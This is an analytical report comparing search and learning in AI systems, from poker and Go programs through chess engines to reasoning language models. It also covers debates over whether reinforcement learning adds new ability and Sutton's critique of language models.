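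The "model" here was a table of strategies, not a neural network, and making it larger meant sorting hands into more groups. In his Stanford slides, he traces the comparison to a medium-sized poker game in the 2017 paper on subgame solving. In that paper, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to an opponent who plays perfectly against it than a flawless strategy would. They used simplified forms of hold'em with two or three betting rounds, for which a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives their results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better.

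| Game | Groups of hands | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round game | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small two-round game | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large two-round game | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large two-round game | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Three-round game | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Three-round game | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small two-round game, search with 200 groups did almost as well as 150 times as many groups (30,000) without search. Search helped much more in the three-round game, where it cut exploitability by a factor of six, while a hundredfold increase in groups only halved it. If each further hundredfold increase also halved it, matching the search would take about 180,000 times as many groups. Brown's figure is plausible as an extrapolation of this kind, but the paper reports no results for a table anywhere near that size, and the figure clearly depends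 on the game.

Search did not always help either. In the large two-round game with 30,000 groups, the simpler search method raised the program's exploitability almost tenfold, from 41 to 397, because it relied on the false assumption that the opponent would follow the blueprint.

Twenty seconds was also a lot of computation, because Libratus ran on 1,200 cores. If it used all of them for 20 seconds in every hand, the match took about 800,000 core-hours, roughly a quarter of what the training took. That is still far less than 100,000 times the training, but Libratus had to repeat the computation for each new match.

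### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

A similar result holds in Go, with a neural network in place of a table. The 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 when it had five seconds a move. The same network rated 3,055 when it simply played the move to which it gave the highest probability, without looking ahead. A 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the games. With a lead of 2,130 points, the weaker side would win about one game in 200,000.

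The network alone came within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. It was about 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. So learning had taken AlphaGo Zero to professional strength, and search during play took it far beyond any human. This comparison doesn't count the searches used to train the network.

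### Leela and Stockfish

Aidan McLaughlin's 2024 essay *AI Search: The Bitter-er Lesson* uses chess to argue for the importance of search. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that, like AlphaZero, learned from self-play. By 2018 the team had noticed that larger networks consistently played better, and even seemed to look several moves ahead without any search. Leela took the championship from Stockfish in 2019. The team then gathered computing power from companies and from friends' graphics cards to train still larger networks. The largest was ready just before the next championship, but Leela lost. McLaughlin attributed the loss to Stockfish's better search.

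He thought language models were in Leela's position. Developers were planning ever larger training runs, but letting existing models think for longer might allow them to start automating AI research right away, without waiting for the giant computing clusters of 2030.

The tournament record partly supports this story. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs, Leela beat Stockfish in the final in spring 2019 and again in spring 2020. Stockfish took the title back that summer by 53.5 points to 46.5. It still judged positions with handwritten rules, which were cruder than Leela's large neural network, but it won by examining far more positions. The margin was modest, though, and Leela had won by the same score in 2019.

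Stockfish took a clear lead only after August 2020, when its developers gave it a small neural network of its own. A chess move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. This lets a single processor core evaluate around a million positions a second. The developers reported an improvement of more than 80 Elo points. They had trained the first network on scores that Stockfish produced after searching, and later networks learned from data collected by the Leela project. By 2024 the developers had deleted the hand-written evaluation.

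Stockfish's dominance therefore owes a good deal to learning, some of it done by Leela. Leela had always searched as well, so the contest compared two different mixtures of learning and search. With a fixed amount of time, a small network with a very large search beat a large network with a smaller search. Stockfish's search is also an awkward example of Sutton's lesson, because people designed many of its rules for skipping unpromising moves and tuned them over enormous numbers of test games.

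### From games to language models

Brown made the argument about language models well before o1. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, a podcast from February 2023, he observed that researchers were scaling up training while the computation used for inference stayed fixed. The methods that had worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, but he predicted that a general way to use more computation on each question would bring "huge, huge gains".

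His reasoning was partly economic. Training costs had grown enormously, but an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a penny, so there was room to spend much more on questions where it was worthwhile. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* in 2025, he said that a developer with a quadrillion dollars might reach superintelligence by training alone, but that actual developers would run out of money long before that point.

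The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to sample many answers and take the most common one. Brown gave the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, whose score on a standard test called MATH rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this kind of voting. The gains stopped before 100 samples. Voting helps only if the right answer is already more common than any particular wrong one, and after enough samples the winner stops changing.

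OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, kept improving as it wrote a longer chain of thought. According to Brown's slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. The slides also show that by 2026, scaffolds (software that runs a model repeatedly or coordinates several copies) kept models working for days or weeks. In the abstract of a Stanford seminar, Brown (2025) said that the olympiad model also achieved the best results on a wide variety of OpenAI's hardest tests outside mathematics.

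This progression is weaker evidence than the poker experiments because each step brought a newly trained model as well as more time, and nobody ran GPT-4o for a week for comparison. The analogy is also imperfect. Libratus and AlphaGo Zero compared explicit alternatives, whereas a reasoning model writes a single stream of text that may or may not contain a search, depending on its training. The progression does show that models can use much more inference compute productively than they could in 2023, as Brown predicted.

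### Scores that depend on the budget

If performance rises with thinking time, a single benchmark score doesn't show how much a model gains from thinking longer. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that developers should instead publish curves of performance against compute. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly at $1 per question and 65% at $100, while another answers 50% and 80%. A customer willing to spend $100 on a hard problem would buy the wrong model if they saw only the $1 scores.

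OpenAI's results for o1 on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad show how much a model's score can rise with more computation at answer time. The same trained model scored 74% with one attempt at each question, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

In a May 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown said that single scores made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because combining a thousand GPT-3 queries produced little that one query could not. With later models, someone who combines many cheap queries may effectively have a more capable system than the one the developer tested.

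Brown is most concerned about safety tests, which measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or biological attack, for example. He said that evaluators typically spend less than $100 on such a test, while a hostile state could easily spend $10 million on inference. He wants evaluators to project their results to much larger budgets. Spending heavily on tests now would also give some warning of what models may soon do cheaply, since a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. But a projection's accuracy depends on the curve it extends, and Brown conceded that the only sure way to know how a model behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month.

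Both sides of the argument about search and learning can use these curves. A steep curve shows that inference compute is valuable, but better training can raise the whole curve. Brown himself thinks people underappreciate how much more newer models achieve with the same amount of thinking.

### The limits Brown accepts

Brown does not think search can replace learning. He told Latent Space that applying the reasoning approach to GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think about chess for a thousand years. He hadn't measured how capable a model must be for reasoning to help, but he noted that researchers had tried chains of thought on very small models and seen little benefit.

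This is a large concession, and it marks a difference from poker. The crudest poker blueprint, with only 200 groups of hands, improved greatly with search because the solver had the exact rules of the game and could work out every legal continuation. A language model has to generate its own candidate steps and usually judge them too, so a weak model searches badly. On this view, years of pretraining made thinking longer worthwhile, and the neglect of search before GPT-4 may have done less harm than Brown's poker results suggest.

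Thinking also helps only with certain questions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown contrasted solving a Sudoku puzzle with naming the capital of Bhutan. Given enough time, a person can try possibilities in the Sudoku and recognise the solution when they find it, but two years of thinking won't bring them any closer to the capital of Bhutan if they don't already know it. Most questions fall between the two. Tic-tac-toe is near the Sudoku end, since all the information is on the board. Brown noted that GPT-4.5 could play it reasonably well without extended reasoning but still made mistakes.

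Brown is also wary of scaffolds. Before o1, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning models made much of that work unnecessary, and that adding such systems to them often made the results worse. In 2025 he called scaffolds a crutch and expected more capable models to replace them, but the longest runs on his own 2026 list still relied on them.

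Letting a model think longer also adds time and expense to every question. In the talk covered by VentureBeat, Brown acknowledged that people often object to waiting minutes or paying dollars for an answer. He replied that they would gladly pay far more for a new cancer treatment, but that does not answer the objection for ordinary chatbot requests.

Elapsed time may be harder to deal with than money. A model writes its chain of thought one token after another, so a longer chain takes longer however many chips a company owns. Running several copies in parallel reduces the delay, but Brown said it uses computation less efficiently. Research slows down too, because if a model thinks for three weeks, its developers must wait at least that long to find out whether a change has improved it. Brown told Latent Space that this was perhaps the strongest reason to expect slower progress in AI. He thought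 the problem could be especially hard in drug discovery, because even after a model has designed a drug, it takes a long time to find out whether the drug extends human life.

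## The case that reasoning models learned to search

In Libratus and AlphaGo Zero, training produced a strategy or a network, and a separate, hand-written program did the searching. Some researchers think that reasoning models have merged learning and search. They argue that reinforcement learning has taught these models to try an approach, check it, abandon it and return to an earlier point, all within one chain of thought. The model's parameters would then determine how it searches, so more training could improve the search. By contrast, training did not change AlphaZero's hand-written rule for choosing what to explore.

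If this is right, it makes little sense to ask whether search or learning did more for a reasoning model. The model searches while it works on a problem, and it searches well because of its training.

### Failed attempts as training data

The idea slightly predates the first reasoning models. In April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues argued in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) that language models plan badly because their training text rarely shows useful mistakes. Most text records the result of a decision and leaves out the false starts.

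They tested this with Countdown, a number game. The player might have to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, using each number once. One solution is 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. There are six possible pairs at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four operations for each pair, so trying everything would mean up to 1,152 sequences.

The researchers trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch on half a million of these problems. One was trained only on correct solutions, and the other on text transcripts of simple search programs, including every dead end. In the transcript for the example above, the program lists five possible first moves, goes back to each in turn, and finally finds that 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. Only 57% of the transcripts reached a solution, but the model trained on them solved 51% of new problems,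 against 26% for the model trained only on correct solutions.

A model that writes out its dead ends uses many more tokens on each problem, so the comparison gave it more inference compute. But the experiment does show that a network can learn to use the extra tokens without a search program running beside it. The model had to work out the result of every move itself and made about two arithmetic errors per transcript, which may be why it did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had imitated.

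Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, rewarding correct ones, which added five or six percentage points. They also reported that the improved models solved about 36% of a set of problems that the search programs had failed to solve when generating the training data. This result makes the models look slightly better than they are, because a different one of the twelve search strategies might have solved many of those problems. The models solved only about 4% of the problems that defeated all twelve, but this is better evidence that training had taken them beyond what they had copied.

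Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, made the same argument about mathematics. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that swings from point to point like the arm of a windmill. The proof takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. The obvious approaches fail, and the proof opens by choosing a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, a choice that looks pointless until you know how the argument ends. Whoever found the proof had to explore before writing that first sentence, and the published version leaves the exploration out.

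Xiang and colleagues represented a textbook solution as a question **q**, steps **s**₁ to **s**ₙ and an answer **a**. The real process runs from **q** through unrecorded thoughts **z**₁ to **z**ₖ, then to the steps and the answer. They called the missing part Meta Chain-of-Thought and proposed training models to produce it.

The researchers gave two reasons for putting this process inside one model instead of in a separate search program. First, different branches in text often express the same idea in different words, and a model that can read all its earlier attempts may avoid repeating them. An outside program lacks this advantage and can be very expensive. When the researchers ran Monte Carlo tree search on one mathematics problem, a single tree used up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. Second, a model that searches in its own text could learn, through reinforcement learning,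 better ways of searching than any algorithm its designers would have chosen.

Xiang and colleagues also looked for signs that existing models already worked this way. On easy problems, o1 wrote about as much as a human solution, and on hard ones it wrote far more, while older models stayed near human length on both. In sample reasoning, o1, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model returned to earlier points and repeated steps, much like text the researchers had produced by writing out a tree search. They claimed only that o1's developers had probably included examples of search in its training, not that o1 ran a tree search when answering.

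### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, soon showed that nobody had to supply such examples deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

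For each training question, the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics, a rule compares each final answer with the known one and gives it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of tests check the answers. The model earns a second reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but the reasoning itself isn't scored.

The training program then scores each answer against the other 15. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, its score is

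*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and all 16 are properly laid out, so only correctness matters. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in correct answers and lowers it for those in wrong answers, in proportion to these scores. It also limits how far one update can go and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

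Rare successes count for more. If only one answer in 16 is correct, it scores +3.87. But if all 16 are wrong, each equals the mean and scores zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 will include at least one correct answer.

The method has no value function and no tree (DeepSeek also tried tree search, without success). Backtracking can emerge anyway because every token in an answer shares that answer's score. When the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the correction. If answers that contain a check or a change of approach are right more often than the others in their group, training makes these steps more common.

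DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model answered each question 16 times, so it wrote more than five million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the math olympiad qualifying exam that OpenAI had used to present o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same pretrained model but received conventional post-training, scored 39.2%.

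Over the same period, the answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Partway through an algebra problem, one intermediate version generated the phrase "aha moment" and started the problem again.

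This record suggests that the model learned to search, but parts of it have simpler explanations. Longer answers contain more of most words, which may explain some of the rise in "wait". DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became much more common, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the model had already seen many worked solutions in its pretraining text, and that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

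To test whether the method depended on copied reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1, which could not have been trained on o1-style reasoning. It scored 22.3% on the exam, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. So the method works without copied reasoning, though it needs a capable model to start from. Two other small models showed no useful gain, and their output became repetitive as their answers grew longer.

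Guo and colleagues also argued that one long chain can achieve more than many short answers, because a later step in a chain can use what an earlier one found, whereas each new answer starts from nothing. On a collection of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, solved 61.8% with 8,793. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though 16 answers would use more tokens than one of R1's chains. The independence of the answers is probably part of the reason, but R1 had also had a great deal of training on mathematics that GPT-4o lacked. The comparison, like the one with DeepSeek-V3, therefore mixes the effect of a longer chain with that of a better model.

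### The same training at a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues from Ant Group and several Chinese universities applied this kind of training to a much larger model and presented the result as an example of Sutton's lesson. Their paper, *Ring-Zero*, compared two pretrained models from the same family after the first stage of reinforcement learning.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
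|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 104 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 7.4 billion | 63 billion |
| Training steps | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.5% | 83.3% |

The larger model learned more from fewer steps, but Tang and colleagues were more struck by how it behaved. The trillion-parameter model organised its reasoning and verified its own results without the special reward they had to design to get the 104-billion-parameter model to do so. It also began to try several methods on one problem, which they described as a "Tree-of-Thought" search inside a single answer. The name comes from a well-known method in which an outside program manages the branches of the search.

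One of their examples concerns a bride at a church door. Her father hands her ten red and ten white roses in random order, and she takes a step towards the church for each red one and a step away for each white one. The model first assumed that she had to get ten steps ahead to enter. Later in the same answer, it instead treated the problem as a random walk that has to rise above zero at least once, checked small cases and settled on a probability of 10/11. Its formula for *n* roses of each colour, *n*/(*n* + 1), correctly gives 1/2 for one of each.

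One would expect from Sutton's essay that a hand-designed reward helps a small system and becomes unnecessary in a larger one. Still, the evidence compares two models, and the researchers illustrated the new behaviours with selected examples. People also designed much of the remaining training process. The team raised the length limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens and rewarded a fixed layout. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they also had the model cut redundant steps from its own solutions and trained it on the shortened versions.

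They also found a reason to doubt that longer answers are a sign of search. In the first stage, they used a loss formula that gives more weight to longer answers, because it encourages a model to start reasoning at length. The model kept writing longer answers even to simple questions that it already got right every time. When they doubled the smaller model's limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its answers nearly doubled in length but its reward barely improved. With a formula that corrects for length, the answers stopped growing. Some of the growth that DeepSeek and others have interpreted as deeper thinking may therefore come from the loss formula.

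### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A model can learn from a question only when at least one of its sampled answers is right. Reinforcement learning might therefore only make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally, which would count against the view that models learn to search.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to once in two. With one attempt each, the trained model looks far better. With 1,024 attempts, both will almost certainly solve the problem, and the difference disappears. If training had given the model a new ability, it should keep its lead however many attempts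 the pretrained model gets.

The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training had made some solutions much more likely and others so rare that they no longer appeared. Yue and colleagues also found that the pretrained models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

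When *k* is large, a model can get the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random picks would include the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the pretrained models' successful answers and found valid reasoning among them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests. Guessing may inflate the pretrained models' scores on the hardest exam questions, but it can't explain the whole result.

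The main reply came from researchers at Nvidia, who thought that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every sample. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, with little change on tasks it already did well. These results support the view that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, at least on unfamiliar kinds of problem. However, the original model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can add to ordinary pretraining.

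The argument continued in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* answered Yue and colleagues in its title. Tang and colleagues measured pass@1024 while training their trillion-parameter model and thought both sides were partly right. The score rose at first, which they called discovery, then levelled off while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing, which they called sharpening. But they concluded that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit, because reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique that was absent from the pretraining text.

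I would put less weight on the word "discovery" than they do.

If a model goes from producing a solution once in 100,000 attempts to once in 1,000, the chance of that solution appearing among 1,024 samples rises from 1% to 64%. Pass@1024 can therefore rise even if the model could already produce every solution it finds. Since a language model gives almost any text some probability, the difference between adding an ability and making an answer likelier is one of degree. In practice, it depends on how many attempts someone can make and whether they can recognise the right one.

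A pretrained model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts is useful to a mathematician with a proof checker but nearly useless to someone who has to take the first answer. Even the sceptical result therefore describes a valuable exchange, in which search during training reduces the number of attempts needed afterwards. In training, R1-Zero searched by writing 16 answers and keeping what worked, and it did this more than 300,000 times. After training of this kind, a model may need only one or two attempts at a problem that used to take hundreds. AlphaZero's training loop did something similar with moves.

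Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, seems to add abilities more readily than reinforcement learning does. Yue and colleagues found that it let models reach solutions they could not reach before. DeepSeek's results fit this finding. A pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. However, distillation requires a stronger model to be trained first.

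Another way to look for a limit is to keep adding compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of test questions the model gets right after training compute *C*, *R*₀ is its score at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain by ten times *C*ₘ, and more compute can add at most the remaining 9%. The curve was predictable enough that the researchers could fit it to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and forecast the rest.

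Many popular refinements changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Others, such as using a larger model or allowing longer answers, changed the ceiling itself. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' view that the starting model is important. But the curve tracks average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model at its ceiling can no longer find new solutions or has only become as reliable as it will get.

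### Chess without search

The merged view also assumes that a network can learn a search procedure, or its results, and use them without an outside program. Chess is a cleaner test of this than language because Stockfish can supply results from any desired amount of search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, took 10 million human games and had Stockfish assess each legal move in every position for 0.05 seconds. This produced about 15 billion assessments, which would take a single processor roughly 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these assessments. The 270-million-parameter model reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It scored each legal move and played the best one, without examining the moves that might follow.

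A network can evidently learn much of what search finds, but this one did not learn all of it. Its rating against other programs was about 2,300, some 400 points below Stockfish when Stockfish had the same 0.05 seconds used to generate the training data. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because it rated several moves as equally winning and had no plan for choosing among them, so the researchers let Stockfish take over in such positions.

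Models hit a similar limit on mazes. Xiang and colleagues described work by Lucas Lehnert and others at Meta, who trained some models to write out the steps of a search before giving a route and others to give the route directly. The two did about equally well on small mazes, but the models that answered directly fell behind as the mazes grew. A network can do only a limited amount of search in one pass, and a chain of thought gives it more passes.

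### Does Leela look ahead?

A network that plays well without an outside search program might have memorised an enormous number of patterns, or it might work through future moves as it processes the board.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's network with search switched off. They used puzzles that had one clear best line and that a weaker network failed to solve. They replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. This changed the network's choice of move unusually strongly when the square was the one where the player's second move would land. They also trained a probe, a small model that identified this second move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

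So the network represents moves it has not yet made, and those representations affect what it plays. Whether this is search is less clear. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that it is not. A probe would also find later moves in a network that had stored familiar patterns. An experienced player who sees a familiar mating pattern, for example, knows the whole sequence at once without comparing it with alternatives. Jenner and colleagues claimed that the network looks ahead along a good line, which is a weaker claim than that it searches among several.

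A 2025 follow-up by Diogo Cruz came closer to supporting the stronger claim. It reported that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one possible continuation, although this varied a lot from position to position. These findings make it less plausible that the network only matches patterns along a single line of play. They do not show a general procedure that would keep working at greater depth, and a network with a fixed number of layers could not run one for long.

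### When a chain of thought counts as search

A language model writes down part of the process. Gandhi and colleagues listed the operations that make up a search, including expanding a position, choosing what to explore next, testing for the goal, discarding poor branches and going back. A model can do some of these in words and others, such as judging how promising a branch is, in its internal computation. This report counts a chain of thought as search if it contains more than one candidate, the model compares them, and the comparison affects which one it keeps. A long calculation that never considers an alternative is not search. The answer about the bride and the roses appears to be search by this definition.

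Some people who deny that reasoning models search mean only that the models don't need a separate search program. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, headlined a December 2024 article "OpenAI's o1 using 'search' was a PSYOP". He argued that o1 needs no separate program to manage a tree when it answers, and that reinforcement learning on a single stream of text is enough to explain its behaviour. Xiang and colleagues could accept that. Guo and colleagues likewise contrast R1's long chains with Monte Carlo tree search and voting, even though they describe the model as backtracking and exploring alternatives.

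A more serious objection is that a model's written reasoning might not be what produces its answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to write out the steps of a search through a maze and then give the route. The models often gave a correct route after steps that made no sense. Models trained on steps taken from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. For those models, the written search cannot have been the reason for the right answer.

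The maze results may not apply to every chain of thought. In Countdown, the solution is part of the transcript, so a model that writes nonsense fails. Long calculations are often similar, because later steps use numbers from earlier ones. But the maze experiments do mean that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are poor evidence of search by themselves. Better evidence would come from editing a chain halfway through, for instance by making a rejected approach succeed, and seeing whether the model changes its answer.

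Even a chain that passes such a test lacks some of what makes tree search dependable. Monte Carlo tree search records every visit and, given enough time, returns to moves it neglected. A model has only its text and the habits that training rewarded, which can include giving up. Tang and colleagues noticed that their model tended to stop reasoning and guess as it neared its length limit, since a guess might earn a reward and an unfinished answer could not. When asked how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in, it began to count them, commented on the time it had spent, and answered 20. The correct answer is 110, because each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of 11 horizontal lines and one of 11 vertical lines. That gives 121 combinations, but in 11 of them the lines meet at a single point and form no triangle.

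## The case that language models do not follow the lesson

Unlike the three views so far, Sutton himself doubts that language models are a success for his lesson. He expects them to end up like the hand-built chess and speech programs in his essay, which worked well for a while and then lost to more general methods. He gave his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

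### What "a classic case" meant

Patel pointed out that many people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that these models use massive computation and keep improving with more of it, up to the limits of the internet. But he said they also build in lots of human knowledge. He conceded that "in some ways it's a classic case of the bitter lesson".

This is less of an endorsement than it sounds out of context. Sutton went on to say that the more human knowledge developers put into the models, the better the models do, "so it feels good". That is the first half of the pattern in his essay, in which built-in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. He expects the second half to follow, with systems that learn from experience performing better and scaling further, which would be another instance of the lesson.

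Sutton has since described the models as an example both of following the lesson and of departing from it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he said that reading the internet had allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, but that the internet is finite and the world is far bigger. He also called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. At MIT in May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, he said we would have to see whether an opposing approach eventually supersedes them. "Eventually" has the same weakness as "ultimately" in the essay, because no success by a language model can refute a forecast without a date.

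Sutton's standard also seems to have become stricter. In 2019 he counted speech recognition and computer vision as victories for learning, although those systems learned from recordings that people had transcribed and photographs they had labelled. By that standard, a network that extracts grammar from text is learning too, because nobody wrote the grammar into it. He now objects to where the data come from, which the essay hardly discussed.

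### No goal, no ground truth, no learning on the job

Sutton thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal about the world, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. He also argued that without a goal, there is no right thing for a model to say.

Sutton uses "ground truth" to mean what actually happens after an action. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to fix an internet connection by restarting the router. Pretraining taught the model what people tend to write at that point in a conversation, but gave it no chance to try the fix and learn how often it works. Sutton therefore describes language models as imitating people who have a model of the world, without having one themselves.

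Patel objected that a language model will predict how a user will respond if you ask it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the answer was not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not change if the user responded differently. His complaint about ground truth therefore depends a good deal on his complaint that the model's parameters stay fixed once people start using it.

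That third complaint is the strongest. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student, base it on what they call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is so much more complex than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. Even the other agents in the world may each have a mind as complex as the agent's own. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like. A language model can keep notes about these things in its prompt, but its parameters don't change.

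In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later restated Sutton's case in terms of computation before answering it. Most of the computation a language model uses goes to running it for users, and the model learns nothing from this. Anyone who believes in making the best use of computation should find that wasteful. The complaint also applies to long chains of thought. A model may take an hour to find a good approach to a problem, but it has to start again the next time unless a developer trains it on the result.

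Sequoia's hosts mentioned a partial exception, Cursor, a programming tool that regularly updates its autocomplete model based on which suggestions users accept. Javed agreed that this was continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because it pools data from a huge number of people and can't teach one person's copy something specific. Updating a network on a single person's experience tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

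### The era of experience

In April 2025 Sutton had set out the alternative with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them, because new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. The two expected agents to learn mainly from data the agents generate themselves, which can improve as the agents do.

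Their first example was AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They also cited DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the change had begun.

Silver and Sutton wanted future agents to have one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. An agent would act directly on its environment, and its rewards would come from the results. Companies often train chatbots instead on the opinions of people who compare answers, which is like having a cook judge a cake recipe by reading it rather than eating the cake. An agent rewarded this way can't discover a recipe that the cook wrongly thinks will fail.

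Silver and Sutton made a similar argument about reasoning. A model trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People improved on these explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton thought AI would have to do the same.

The paper's claim that progress from supervised learning on human data was "demonstrably slowing" matched OpenAI's flat pretraining loss at the time, but not the rapid fall in 2026. Its emphasis on reinforcement learning has held up much better. The paper was also more favorable to existing methods than Sutton has been since. Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation, and that a language model could help an agent plan.

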